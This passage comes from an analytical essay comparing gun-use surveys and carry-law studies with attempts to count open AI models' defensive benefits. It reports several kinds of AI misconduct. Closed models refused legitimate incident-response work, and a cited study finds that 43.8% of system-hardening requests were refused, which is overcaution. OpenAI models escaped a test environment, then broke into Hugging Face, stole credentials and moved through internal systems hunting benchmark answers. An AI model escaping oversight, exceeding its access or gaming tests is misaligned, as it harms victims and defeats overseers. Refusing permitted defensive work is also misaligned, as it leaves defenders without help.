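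They also think that false reports are hard to keep up. A respondent can deny a real incident with one word, but inventing one means improvising consistent answers to many questions over the telephone. Only 24% of the defenders reported firing the gun and 8% reported wounding anyone, which is less than one would expect if people were making up stories to look heroic.

Smith (1997), in *A Call for a Truce in the DGU War*, pointed out that follow-up questions are a weak check on a survey answer because the same person answers them and will repeat the same mistake. A doctor, by contrast, confirms a doubtful screening test with a second, independent test. Someone who has misdated a real incident, for example, will still describe it accurately and in convincing detail. Smith also doubted that people distrust the Census Bureau, whose surveys usually get better cooperation than others, and found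 no good evidence that most defensive uses involve illegal behaviour. No one had studied whether the public sees defensive gun use as heroic or shameful.

The best evidence for concealment comes from surveys of drug use, where a hair or urine test can check the answers. Kleck and Gertz cite a study of 114 people under arrest, 85 of whom tested positive for cocaine. Of these, 61 had denied using it, and none of the other 29 people had falsely claimed to. This is strong evidence that people hide illegal acts, but it shows almost nothing about false positives, because an error rate of 1.3% would produce less than one false claim among 29 people. In another study they cite, 16 of 86 people falsely denied cocaine use and one claimed use that the test did not confirm. At most 70 of the 86 can have tested negative, so that one person represents a false-positive rate of at least 1.4%, which is higher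 than the rate Hemenway's argument needs. A single case proves little, and people may be more willing to exaggerate self-defence than cocaine use.

### Checks against burglaries and gunshot wounds

Hemenway also checked details of the telephone survey against other records. About a third of the reported incidents involved burglary. Scaled up to the whole country, that would be at least as many defensive gun uses as there were burglaries of occupied homes in the victimisation survey. The 8% who thought they had wounded or killed someone would amount to 207,000 incidents a year, but emergency rooms treated only about 100,000 people a year for nonfatal gunshot injuries from any cause. Hemenway concluded that the telephone survey's estimate of defensive gun use was far too high.

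Kleck and Gertz replied that neither record gives an upper limit. The victimisation survey misses many burglaries, and a burglar with a minor gunshot wound has good reason to avoid hospital, where staff must report such wounds to the police. They also warned against scaling up small subgroups, since only seventeen people in their own survey claimed to have wounded anyone. The National Research Council agreed that Hemenway's conclusion was premature. As an example of how unstable such figures are, it cited a similar survey from which Cook and Ludwig estimated 322,000 defensive gun uses a year against rape and sexual assault, with a 95% confidence interval from 12,000 to 632,000.

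The point about small subgroups is fair. The defence of the wounding figure is less convincing, because Kleck and Gertz had doubted that figure from the start. It implied that 53% of the people who shot at an adversary hit someone, while police officers do so in about 37% of such incidents. They suspected that some respondents remembered their shooting as more accurate than it was. If so, people give flattering wrong answers to the detailed questions that Kleck and Gertz rely on to expose false reports. Smith also noted that women made up 46% of the defenders in the survey, but only about a fifth of gun owners and 14% of the civilians who lawfully killed someone.

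Kleck and Gertz's last argument is that other surveys agree with theirs. Their 1995 article lists eleven earlier ones that yield more than 700,000 uses a year after adjustment, some paid for by supporters of gun control and some by opponents. The Police Foundation's national survey, which Cook and Ludwig analysed, gave a comparable estimate of 2.45 million. The National Research Council, however, wrote that it "found no comfort in numbers". The agreement rules out one careless polling firm as the source of the result, but not an error that all the surveys share. They all ask many people directly about a rare event, and if about one person in a hundred answers such questions wrongly, every one of these surveys will find millions of uses.

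### Attempts to reconcile the estimates

Smith tried to reconcile the two figures by correcting each for its likely errors. The latest estimate from the victimisation survey was then 108,000. Smith doubled it to 216,000, assuming that half of the people who use a gun defensively don't mention it unless asked. Cook and Ludwig's data suggested that between 16% and 42% of defensive uses involve crimes that the survey does not cover, such as trespassing. Allowing for those raised the estimate to between 256,500 and 373,000.

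For the direct surveys, Smith averaged Kleck and Gertz's lower estimate with 1.46 million, another figure from the Police Foundation survey, and got 1.81 million. Assuming that telescoping, minus forgetting, inflates this by half, the corrected figure is about 1.21 million (1.81 ÷ 1.5). The ratio between the two sides' estimates falls from more than 30:1 to between 3.2:1 and 4.7:1. (Smith gives 5.6 as the upper end, which is the ratio before the allowance for uncovered crimes.) Smith called the corrections reasonable but mostly unconfirmed, and they account for much of the gap only because each one is large.

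McDowall and colleagues later tested one of the explanations. They asked the same 3,006 people both sets of questions, in random order, so that the sampling, promise of confidentiality and recall period were identical. The questions from the victimisation survey drew about a third as many reports. If this held nationally, the wording and filtering of the questions would explain a factor of 3 in the 22-fold difference, leaving a factor of about 7 for everything else. But the sample overrepresented gun owners, and the experiment could not show which set of questions people had answered more truthfully.

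The National Research Council did not choose among the estimates. It found no factual basis for deciding whether reporting errors push them up or down, and thought much of the disagreement came from an ill-defined question. Only the telephone survey can include people who acted before any crime took place. The Council's example is a person who always carries a handgun in a visible holster, which could count as no defensive uses, one a day, or one for every criminal deterred by seeing the gun. The Council recommended experiments that vary one survey feature at a time, as McDowall's did, instead of repeating the same design.

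### The newest national surveys

Thirty years later, the answer still depends on the method. The largest recent direct survey is the 2026 National Firearms Survey by William English of Georgetown University, described in American Rifleman's *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating—and Politically Incorrect* (2026). The magazine belongs to the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights lobby. English asked 16,688 gun owners whether they had ever defended themselves, their family or their property with a firearm, "even if it was not fired or displayed", and 37.6% said they had. The estimated number of defensive uses was 2.2 million a year, up from 1.67 million in the 2021 edition. In 76.3% of incidents, nobody fired the gun.

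English's definition is wider than Kleck and Gertz's. It doesn't require that the gun be shown or mentioned, and 8.4% of the incidents were against animals. If the annual figure includes the animal incidents, removing them leaves about 2.0 million. The survey also asks about a whole lifetime, so the result depends on how well people remember when incidents happened years ago.

*Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use* (Anestis, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 8,009 people from a standing panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits to represent American adults. The analysis covers the 3,000 who had access to a firearm and answered questions about whether they had mentioned a gun to someone who was threatening them, shown it, fired it nearby, or fired it at the person. Among them, 91.7% had never done any of these. In the past year, about 0.7% had mentioned a gun,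 0.7% had shown one, 0.3% had fired nearby and 0.2% had fired at the person.

Anestis and colleagues conclude that defensive gun use is rare, and that making it central to gun policy misrepresents the risks of having a gun. Yet they estimate 489,000 defensive incidents a year in which someone fires a gun, and English's figures imply about 520,000 (23.7% of 2.2 million). These annual figures are close even though the two surveys' estimates of how many people have ever used a gun in self-defence differ by a factor of more than four. The agreement may be partly luck, since Anestis and colleagues' estimate rests on about fourteen respondents. They caution that such rare answers are unreliable and may include false positives. As many people in their sample reported having been shot in the past year as reported shooting at a threat.

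Estimates from the victimisation survey have changed little. Anestis and colleagues cite an analysis covering 35 years in which crime victims reported an average of 61,000 to 65,000 defensive uses a year. Everytown (2025), a gun-control organisation, used the same survey to estimate about 69,000, and concluded that fewer than one in 25 of the 1.67 million uses in English's earlier estimate occur. That conclusion holds only if the survey misses almost no defensive uses, which is the point in dispute.

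### From uses to harm prevented

Even a perfect count of defensive gun uses would not be a count of harm prevented, which also depends on the counterfactual for each use. Roughly,

harm prevented = number of uses × (chance of harm without the gun − chance of harm with it).

A higher count of defensive gun uses can go with a smaller benefit. Suppose there are 116,000 uses a year, all by people under attack, and the gun lowers the chance of injury by 30 percentage points. Guns then prevent 34,800 injuries a year. If there are 2.5 million uses, but most involve a prowler who would have left anyway, the average reduction might be 1 point, and guns would prevent 25,000 injuries. Similarly, counting the software flaws that defenders find with an AI model doesn't measure how many break-ins they prevent.

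Kleck and Gertz asked defenders what would have happened if they had not used a gun, and 15.7% answered that someone "almost certainly" would have died. Applied to the national estimate of defensive gun uses, that share implies as many as 400,000 lives saved a year, about ten times the 38,323 gun deaths of every kind in 1991, the highest yearly total until then. Kleck and Gertz acknowledged that nobody can know how many of these uses saved a life, but argued that if even a tenth of these respondents were right, guns would save more lives than they take. But nothing in the data supports a tenth over a hundredth, since the 15.7% amounts to about 33 people guessing what would have happened.

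Comparing victims who used a gun with victims who did not is more informative. In Kleck's figures from the victimisation survey, 12.8% of robbery victims who defended themselves with a gun were injured, compared with 23.6% of those who did nothing to protect themselves. But the two groups may have differed in other ways. People who keep a gun within reach may be better prepared in general, which would make guns look more effective than they are. Or they may draw a gun only in the most dangerous situations, which would make guns look less effective than they are. The National Research Council also noticed that Kleck treats the survey as accurate for this purpose while arguing that it misses more than two million defensive uses a year. If it misses that many, the few it records may not be typical.

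A count of defensive gun uses can also understate the protection guns provide. If a burglar avoids a street because its residents are armed, there is no incident to report.

Comparisons of defensive gun uses with gun crimes can be biased when the two counts come from different surveys. Kleck and Gertz concluded that defensive uses are three to five times as common as criminal ones, but they took the defensive uses from their own survey and the crimes from the victimisation survey. If direct questions produce too many reports and filtered questions too few, this method will make protection look more common than crime regardless of which is actually more common. Anestis and colleagues asked the same people about both. For the past year, 40 people reported being threatened with a gun and 20 reported showing one to somebody who was threatening them. False positives could affect both numbers,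 and everyone in the sample had access to a gun, but the method does not build in a bias towards either count.

Finally, some reported defensive uses may be aggression. As *Disparities in the prevalence and reporting of civilian justifiable firearm homicide* notes, a survey captures only the respondent's view of whether the use was justified. Two men who threaten each other in a car park may both describe it as self-defence. Kleck and Gertz did not try to judge whether their respondents had acted lawfully, but they did estimate how many of the incidents could have been fights of this kind. Only 11% involved a male defender and no crime other than assault. They also suspected that people tend not to mention doubtful cases. In Anestis and colleagues' survey, about 60% of those who had ever fired at a threatening person had been shot at some time themselves, compared with 2% of the whole sample.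 Such people may face more real danger, or they may be more involved in violence as both aggressors and victims.

Counting an aggressive gun use as defensive adds a nonexistent benefit to a net estimate and also omits the harm the use caused. Suppose that of 100 reported defensive uses, 80 each prevented an injury and 20 were threats that each caused one. Counting all 100 as protective gives a net benefit of 100 injuries prevented, when the correct figure is 80 − 20 = 60, so the 20 misclassified uses produce an error of 40.

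## Counting the protective uses of open models

Software flaws leave better records than defensive gun uses. A maintainer who fixes a flaw usually publishes the fix, and many flaws get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An analyst can check these records without relying on anyone's memory, but they don't show how many attacks a fix prevented.

Each available count is misleading for a different reason. Downloads are easy to count, but the person downloading a model may be a defender, an attacker or neither. Counts of flaws found include false alarms and flaws that others had already reported. Counts of CVEs that credit a particular model omit flaws whose finders did not name their tool and flaws that companies quietly fixed in their own software. Counts of patches come closest to measuring protection, but a patch doesn't protect users who never install it.

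### From a flaw found to an attack prevented

After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to report it to the software's maintainers, who have to confirm that it is real and release a repair, or patch. Users then have to install the patch. Even then, finding the flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have used it against one of those users.

In the following example, defenders use a newly released open model for a year. All the rates are invented.

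| Step | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds possible flaws | | 10,000 flaws |
| Defenders report them | 50% | 5,000 flaws |
| Maintainers confirm them | 60% | 3,000 flaws |
| Maintainers release a patch | 50% | 1,500 flaws |
| Attackers would have used the flaw | 2% | 30 flaws |
| Each of these would have led to break-ins | 20 per flaw | 600 break-ins |
| The intended victims install the patch in time | 60% | 360 break-ins prevented |
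| Other tools would not have prevented them anyway | two-thirds | 240 break-ins prevented by the release |

Defenders find about 42 possible flaws for every break-in that the release prevents. The least certain rates affect the result as much as the others. If attackers would have used 0.5% of the patched flaws instead of 2%, the release would prevent 60 break-ins instead of 240, and no one could tell from any record which rate was right.

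The rates also depend on one another. If maintainers have time to write only 1,500 patches a year, a model that finds 20,000 possible flaws may prevent no more break-ins than one that finds 10,000. It may even prevent fewer, because sorting the extra reports leaves maintainers less time to write patches. Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw, then attack users who have not updated. The estimate should count any resulting break-ins as harm.

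### What Project Glasswing counted

The fullest public record of these steps comes from a closed programme. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software.

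Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, examined the public ledger of those findings and counted only 217 marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). VulnCheck counted another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

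The 10,000 flaws and the 217 fixes cover different software, so it would be wrong to conclude that only 217 of the 10,000 were fixed. The 217 fixes are for open-source findings, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes a count at each stage. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products never appear in the ledger.

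| Open-source findings at 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside review, so the stages do not form a single sequence. Some maintainers had asked to receive reports this way.

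Anthropic's figure of 629 patches includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck's 217 includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The apparent pace of repair depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck found 15 new fixes between early September and early November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's count was 421, so by that measure maintainers patched another 208 flaws over roughly the same period.

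Even 629 patches cover only 12% of the reported flaws and less than 2% of the possible ones. These percentages are low partly because many of the reports are recent, and maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a finder publishes the details. In September the ledger held about 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported. If all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had patched about 27% of them by November. An analyst could estimate the patch rate properly by taking all the flaws reported in one month and counting how many had a patch after, say, six months.

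The share of findings confirmed as real also depends on who reviews them. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total, and Anthropic gives them the most serious-looking ones first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed a much smaller share of the unreviewed reports. Of 34 that they published, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. One project cannot establish a general rate, but Garrity found a similar disagreement about severity across the ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

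Some of the flaws would have been fixed without Glasswing, so finding them again prevented no attacks. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck had earlier described a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another security company, AISLE, found and fixed first.

Attackers have used two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck presents this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were dangerous, but it could equally mean that defenders patched them in time. Telling these apart requires knowing what share of the flaws attackers would have found and used if nobody had reported them. That share is 2% in the example above.

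### What this implies for open tools

Glasswing's largest losses come after the search, when people have to check the findings and repair the code. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes its own human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The maintainers are short of time too. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work for almost three weeks in September and October. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching in that field.

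Publishing a model's weights does not give these volunteers more time. It could make their work harder, because thousands of unconnected users may run the same model on the same popular program and report the same flaws. Anthropic, a single organisation, marked more than 1,600 of its own ledger entries as duplicates.

Organisations that search their own code avoid much of this delay. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to the fact that they were fixing their own software. An open model could help in the same way, particularly at organisations that cannot send their code elsewhere. But organisations have no reason to publish what they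 fix in their own code, so the most effective protective uses of open models may be the hardest to count.

Attackers need fewer steps than defenders: they have to find one flaw, turn it into a working attack and reach a victim who has not patched it, without waiting for a maintainer. If attackers and defenders each find the same number of additional flaws, attackers could therefore benefit first. However, one patch can protect millions of users, while attackers still have to break into each target. The Glasswing figures cannot show which effect is larger, because they include no attackers and stop before users install the patches.

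### Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, used one of them to investigate a break-in on its own systems. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes an attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing, which let the agent run its own code on a Hugging Face machine. It then gained wider control, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

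Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to leading closed models through the developers' commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which in Hugging Face's words "refused a large part of that work".

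The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, then about a month old, and ran it on their own machines. With its help they reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The log and the credentials in it also never left the company. An early report, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), also credited GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis.

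The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. They had escaped from a restricted test environment and were searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to a security benchmark. Their attack ran from 9 to 13 July.

This case shows that safeguards on closed models can block a legitimate defender during an incident, and that an open model can do the work instead. Hugging Face adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines beforehand.

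The harm that GLM-5.2 prevented is much less clear. The agent had already broken in and taken credentials, so the model helped by shortening the time before the team knew which ones to replace. That has expected value, because somebody might have used the stolen credentials during the extra days. But the attackers wanted test answers, and possibly nobody would have misused the credentials.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depended on this particular release. Anthropic already had a scheme that relaxed some safeguards for vetted security professionals, and Hugging Face does not mention applying to it in its disclosure. The scheme is now broader. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, its "Defense Access" tier covers incident response and malware analysis, and independent researchers can apply. A company approved in advance might not be blocked today, but one that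 first applied during an attack would still have to wait. An older open model might also have been good enough, since reading a log is a different task from finding new flaws, but Hugging Face reported no comparison with one. The case is therefore better evidence for having some capable open model available than for publishing the newest.

A single case also doesn't show how often closed models turn defenders away. Nobody writes a news story when a closed model helps with an investigation. To estimate a rate, researchers must choose a set of defensive requests without knowing which ones the models will refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real examples from a cyber-defence competition for American college students. The models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They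 refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening systems against attack.

The study shows that refusals can be common, but its rates may be out of date. Promptfoo's *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a catalogue entry on the study, lists the models tested as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all far older than those Hugging Face tried. Llama is an open-weight model, so publishing weights alone does not stop refusals, although users can train the model not to refuse.

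### The case for openness

Supporters of open models believe that attackers will get capable AI whatever the leading developers do, so restrictions mainly slow down people who follow the rules. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" and that openness is the fastest way to equip everyone, "not just the biggest companies". *The safety penalty*, from the large security firm Cisco Talos, similarly warns that attackers can choose a model that does not refuse them, while most defenders depend on services that do.

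Users can also lose access to a closed model, whereas neither a government nor a developer can withdraw open weights that a hospital has already downloaded. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports their warning that the block would weaken American defences.

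Benefits to defenders are the easiest to compare with harm, because both can be measured in break-ins prevented or caused. But closed models are also becoming more useful to defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns the flaws and suggested patches, without letting the customer instruct the model directly. The company is also giving $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software. When estimating the benefit of an open release, an analyst should count only the defenders whom such programs do not reach, or reach too late.

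A low price saves defenders money and lets them run more searches. The break-ins prevented by the extra searches count directly in the estimate, but the savings can be included only after the analyst decides how much a prevented break-in is worth. AISI's cost comparison suggests that the savings can be large, but the cheaper model it used was an older open model. A new release lowers the price only of tasks that older open models cannot do.

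The privacy benefit of open models is partly measurable. The flaws a bank finds only because it can check its code in-house, and the leaks it avoids, should be counted on the same scale as harm. But many people also value privacy even when no leak would have followed, and a count of break-ins leaves that out. Organisations that must keep their data in-house cannot use a closed service, but they can use an older open model if it is good enough for the job.

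Safety researchers can inspect and retrain an open model, and use it to check developers' claims. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its results without releasing the details. If the model were open, outsiders could rerun the search behind those results. Better research may prevent a great deal of harm, but years later and in ways that nobody can trace to one release. Any number for this benefit is a guess, and an analyst should show it separately from better-supported figures. Developers can give researchers special access to closed models, but the developers then decide what the researchers may study. Older open models are enough for many experiments, but not for studying abilities that only the newest models have.

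The argument about power is the hardest to fit into a net estimate. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the leading closed laboratories a "duopoly" by revenue and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. On this view, a few companies should not decide who may use an important technology, even if they would decide well. Closed models cannot provide the benefit of less concentrated power, however cheap or helpful they become. Older open models provide some of it, but less as they fall further behind, because customers who need the best model have to return to the same few companies. Weighing this benefit against prevented break-ins requires a value judgement about how much it is worth.

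Some of these benefits overlap, although advocates often list them as if they could be added together. For example, a hospital might adopt an open model because it is private, cheap and available without vetting, and so avoid one break-in. Counting that break-in separately under each of the three advantages would triple the benefit.

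## Comparing states that changed their gun-carrying laws

Studies of right-to-carry laws compare crime in a state after the law changed with an estimate of what it would have been under the old rules, rather than counting defensive gun uses. The difference includes all of the law's effects on crime, including crimes that nobody attempted for fear of an armed victim. But it is only as accurate as the estimate.

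### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a state with 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people adopts a right-to-carry law, and the rate falls to 450 over the next ten years. In similar states that kept their old rules, the rate falls from 500 to 400 over the same period. Supporters of the law could cite the 10% fall in the first state, even though the rate fell twice as much in the others.

| Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Before | After | Change |
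|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting state | 500 | 450 | −50 |
| Comparison states | 500 | 400 | −100 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −50 − (−100) = +50 |

If the adopting state would otherwise have followed the comparison states, its crime rate would have fallen to 400 per 100,000 people. On that assumption, the law led to 50 more crimes per 100,000 people, an increase of 12.5%, even though crime fell. This method is called difference-in-differences because the researcher subtracts one change from another. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the states and national swings that affect them all equally.

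People still argue using only data from the states that changed their laws. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down New York's restrictive carry law, and six states had to loosen their permit rules. California Insider later reported that violent crime had fallen in all six, and that New Jersey's murder rate had dropped from 3.9 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 2.4 in 2024. We can't tell from these figures what the new rules did without knowing how crime changed in other states over the same years.

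The method depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that places that changed a law would otherwise have moved as the comparison places did. Nobody can check this for the years after adoption, because nobody can observe the adopting state without its law. Researchers can check the years before. If crime in the two groups moved together for a decade, it is more plausible that it would have gone on doing so, although a comparison state might still have hired thousands of police officers in the year the other state changed its law. (Charles Manski and John Pepper instead calculate a range of possible effects, assuming only that the trends would not have diverged by more than a set amount.)

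Trends can also be parallel on one scale and not on another. Suppose the crime rate falls from 500 to 450 per 100,000 people in the adopting state and from 200 to 170 in a comparison state. The rate fell by 50 in the adopting state and by 30 in the other, so the law appears to have prevented 20 crimes per 100,000 people. But the rate fell by 10% in the adopting state and by 15% in the other, so in percentage terms the law appears harmful. Most researchers on carry laws use logarithms of the crime rate, which amounts to comparing percentage changes.

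With many states and years, they usually fit a single equation:

ln(*crime*ᵢₜ) = *state*ᵢ + *year*ₜ + *δ* × *law*ᵢₜ + controls + error.

Here *i* is the state and *t* is the year. The *state* term accounts for each state's usual level of crime, and the *year* term accounts for nationwide changes from year to year. The *law* term is 0 before a state adopts the law and 1 afterwards, so *δ* is the law's estimated effect. A *δ* of 0.05 means about 5% more crime. Controls are other measurements, such as income or the share of young men in the population, that might explain why a state's crime departed from the national pattern.

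### Lott and Mustard's estimate

Lott and Mustard (1996), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, applied this approach to 3,054 counties from 1977 to 1992. This was a considerable advance on earlier studies, one of which was widely cited but used only three cities in Florida and one each in Mississippi and Oregon. Others had compared average crime rates without controlling for other factors.

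Lott and Mustard argued that these laws work because the guns are concealed. A criminal can't tell who is carrying a hidden gun, so each permit holder makes it riskier to attack anyone, armed or not. They pointed out that only 13% of burglaries in the United States are of occupied homes, compared with almost half in Canada and Britain, and attributed the difference to American burglars' fear of being shot.

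Their model controlled for arrest rates, income, population density and the shares of 36 demographic groups. In the version Lott published in 2000, the laws reduced murder by about 8%, rape by 5% and aggravated assault by 7%. Property crime rose by about 3%, which Lott and Mustard had attributed to criminals switching to offences in which they don't meet the victim. They calculated that if the remaining states had adopted such laws in 1992, the country would have avoided about 1,570 murders a year, or about 1,500 in the journal version (Lott and Mustard, 1997).

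Their data end in 1992, when violence linked to crack cocaine was near its peak. The epidemic was worst in large cities, most of them in states that had not adopted right-to-carry laws. Crack is therefore a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups and affects crime independently of the law.

A confounder of this kind can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the law has no effect, and adopting states stay at 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people throughout. Crack raises the rate in the comparison states from 500 to 650 by 1992, and the rate returns to 500 by 2000. A researcher whose data stop in 1992 sees a rise of 150 in the comparison states and none in the adopting states, and concludes that the law prevented 150 crimes per 100,000 people. Another researcher studies states that adopted the law in 1992 and follows them to 2000. The rate in the comparison states falls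 by 150 over that period, so the law appears to have caused 150 crimes per 100,000 people. Crack could therefore have contributed to both Lott and Mustard's result and the opposite results that came later.

### The National Research Council's committee

The National Research Council's committee tested how well Lott's findings held up when it changed the years and control variables. Its chapter gives these estimates, all from the same corrected county data.

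| Years | Controls | Violent crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1992 | Lott and Mustard's | −1.8% | −9.0% |
| 1977–1992 | None | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| 1977–2000 | Lott and Mustard's | +4.1% | −8.3% |
| 1977–2000 | None | +12.9% | −2.0% |

The versions without controls account for differences between counties and for national swings in crime. The committee wanted to know whether crime had visibly fallen in the adopting states relative to the others, and found that it had not. It did not recommend leaving out controls, but the reductions appeared only after researchers added dozens of them, and researchers could reasonably disagree about which ones to include.

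A result has model dependence when its size or sign changes with reasonable statistical choices, as the estimates for violent crime clearly did. The estimates also depended on which places were included. Using only large counties, Dan Black and Daniel Nagin estimated that the laws cut murder by 9%, but by only 1% when they left out Florida. Their separate estimates for each state included a 28% fall in murder in Florida and a 72% rise in West Virginia, where only one county was large enough to include.

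In Lott's second model, a law changes how fast crime grows each year instead of shifting the level of crime once. This model still showed violent crime slowing after adoption when the committee added data up to 2000. But the large falls came about nine years after the laws passed, so the laws are an unlikely cause. When the committee limited the data to the first five years or fewer after adoption, the estimate for murder changed from a fall to a slight rise.

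The committee concluded that the evidence did not establish whether the laws raised or lowered crime. It predicted that more studies of the same kind would not settle the question unless many more states changed their laws. It also called for new methods and data.

James Q. Wilson agreed with the other committee members about every crime except murder. All four murder estimates in the table are negative, and Wilson thought nearly all the others were too. NRA-ILA (2005), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes his dissent, in which he found it "hard" to understand why anyone called these findings fragile. In the National Research Council's *Committee Response to Wilson’s Dissent*, the other members replied that several published estimates were positive and many were statistically indistinguishable from zero. They added that some of the published results had to be wrong,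 since they contradicted each other, and that Wilson had offered no test for telling which were right.

Wilson was right that the murder estimates were steadier than the others. But their size ranged from 1% to 9% depending on the choice of years and controls. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all came from much the same data and equation.

### Longer data and a test of parallel trends

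*Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) extended the data to 2014, adding 14 years and eleven adopting states. Between 1977 and 2014, violent crime fell by 42.3% in the states that never adopted such a law, but by only 4.3% in the states that adopted one during those years. The states that never adopted one had started at a much higher rate, 669 violent crimes per 100,000 people compared with 389, so their rates had further to fall.

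Donohue, Aneja and Weber then controlled for police numbers, imprisonment, income, poverty, unemployment, beer consumption and six demographic groups, among other things. They estimated that the laws raised violent crime by 9.0% and property crime by 6.5%. The estimate for murder was close to zero, but so imprecise that the true effect could have been a 10% fall or a 10% rise.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber used Lott and Mustard's controls with the same longer data and found a 1.4% fall in violent crime, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reduction that Lott and Mustard reported thus disappeared with the longer data. Donohue, Aneja and Weber also used these controls in Lott's second model, in which a law changes the yearly growth of crime, and found a statistically significant 6% to 7% rise in murder after ten years.

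Donohue, Aneja and Weber objected to Lott and Mustard's choice of controls. The model left out police and prisons, both of which affect crime. Its arrest rate divides arrests by crimes, so the number of crimes appears on both sides of the equation. The 36 demographic groups overlap so closely that the equation can't separate their effects. Its estimates implied, for example, that one group of men in their thirties hugely increased violent crime and that women of the same age and race reduced it by even more.

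They also changed the controls one set at a time. Replacing the 36 demographic groups with their own six changed the estimate from a 1.4% fall in violent crime to a 10.0% rise. Then adding controls for police and prisons, which Lott and Mustard had left out, made almost no difference. So the two camps' estimates differ almost entirely because of how they adjust for age, race and sex.

To choose between the models, Donohue, Aneja and Weber tested for parallel trends. They estimated the difference in violent crime between adopting and other states for each year from ten years before adoption to ten years after, rather than one average effect. A good model should show differences near zero before adoption, with no slope. Their model did so for the eight years before adoption, and violent crime started to rise in the year the laws took effect. With Lott and Mustard's controls, crime in the adopting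 states fell relative to the others by about five percentage points over the decade before adoption, then rose by about six in the decade after. Averaging the years on each side of this V-shaped path gives a difference close to zero, which hides the rise after adoption.

This is a good reason to prefer the newer model for violent crime, but it is not proof. Donohue, Aneja and Weber chose the controls themselves, and a model that passes the test for the years before a law can still be inaccurate for the years after it.

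### Building a synthetic Texas

The equation uses every state without the law to estimate what would have happened in each state with it, however different the states are. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of comparison places, chosen to match one place's history before it changed its law. Donohue, Aneja and Weber built one for each of 33 adopting states. They built the one for Texas, whose law took effect in January 1996, as follows.

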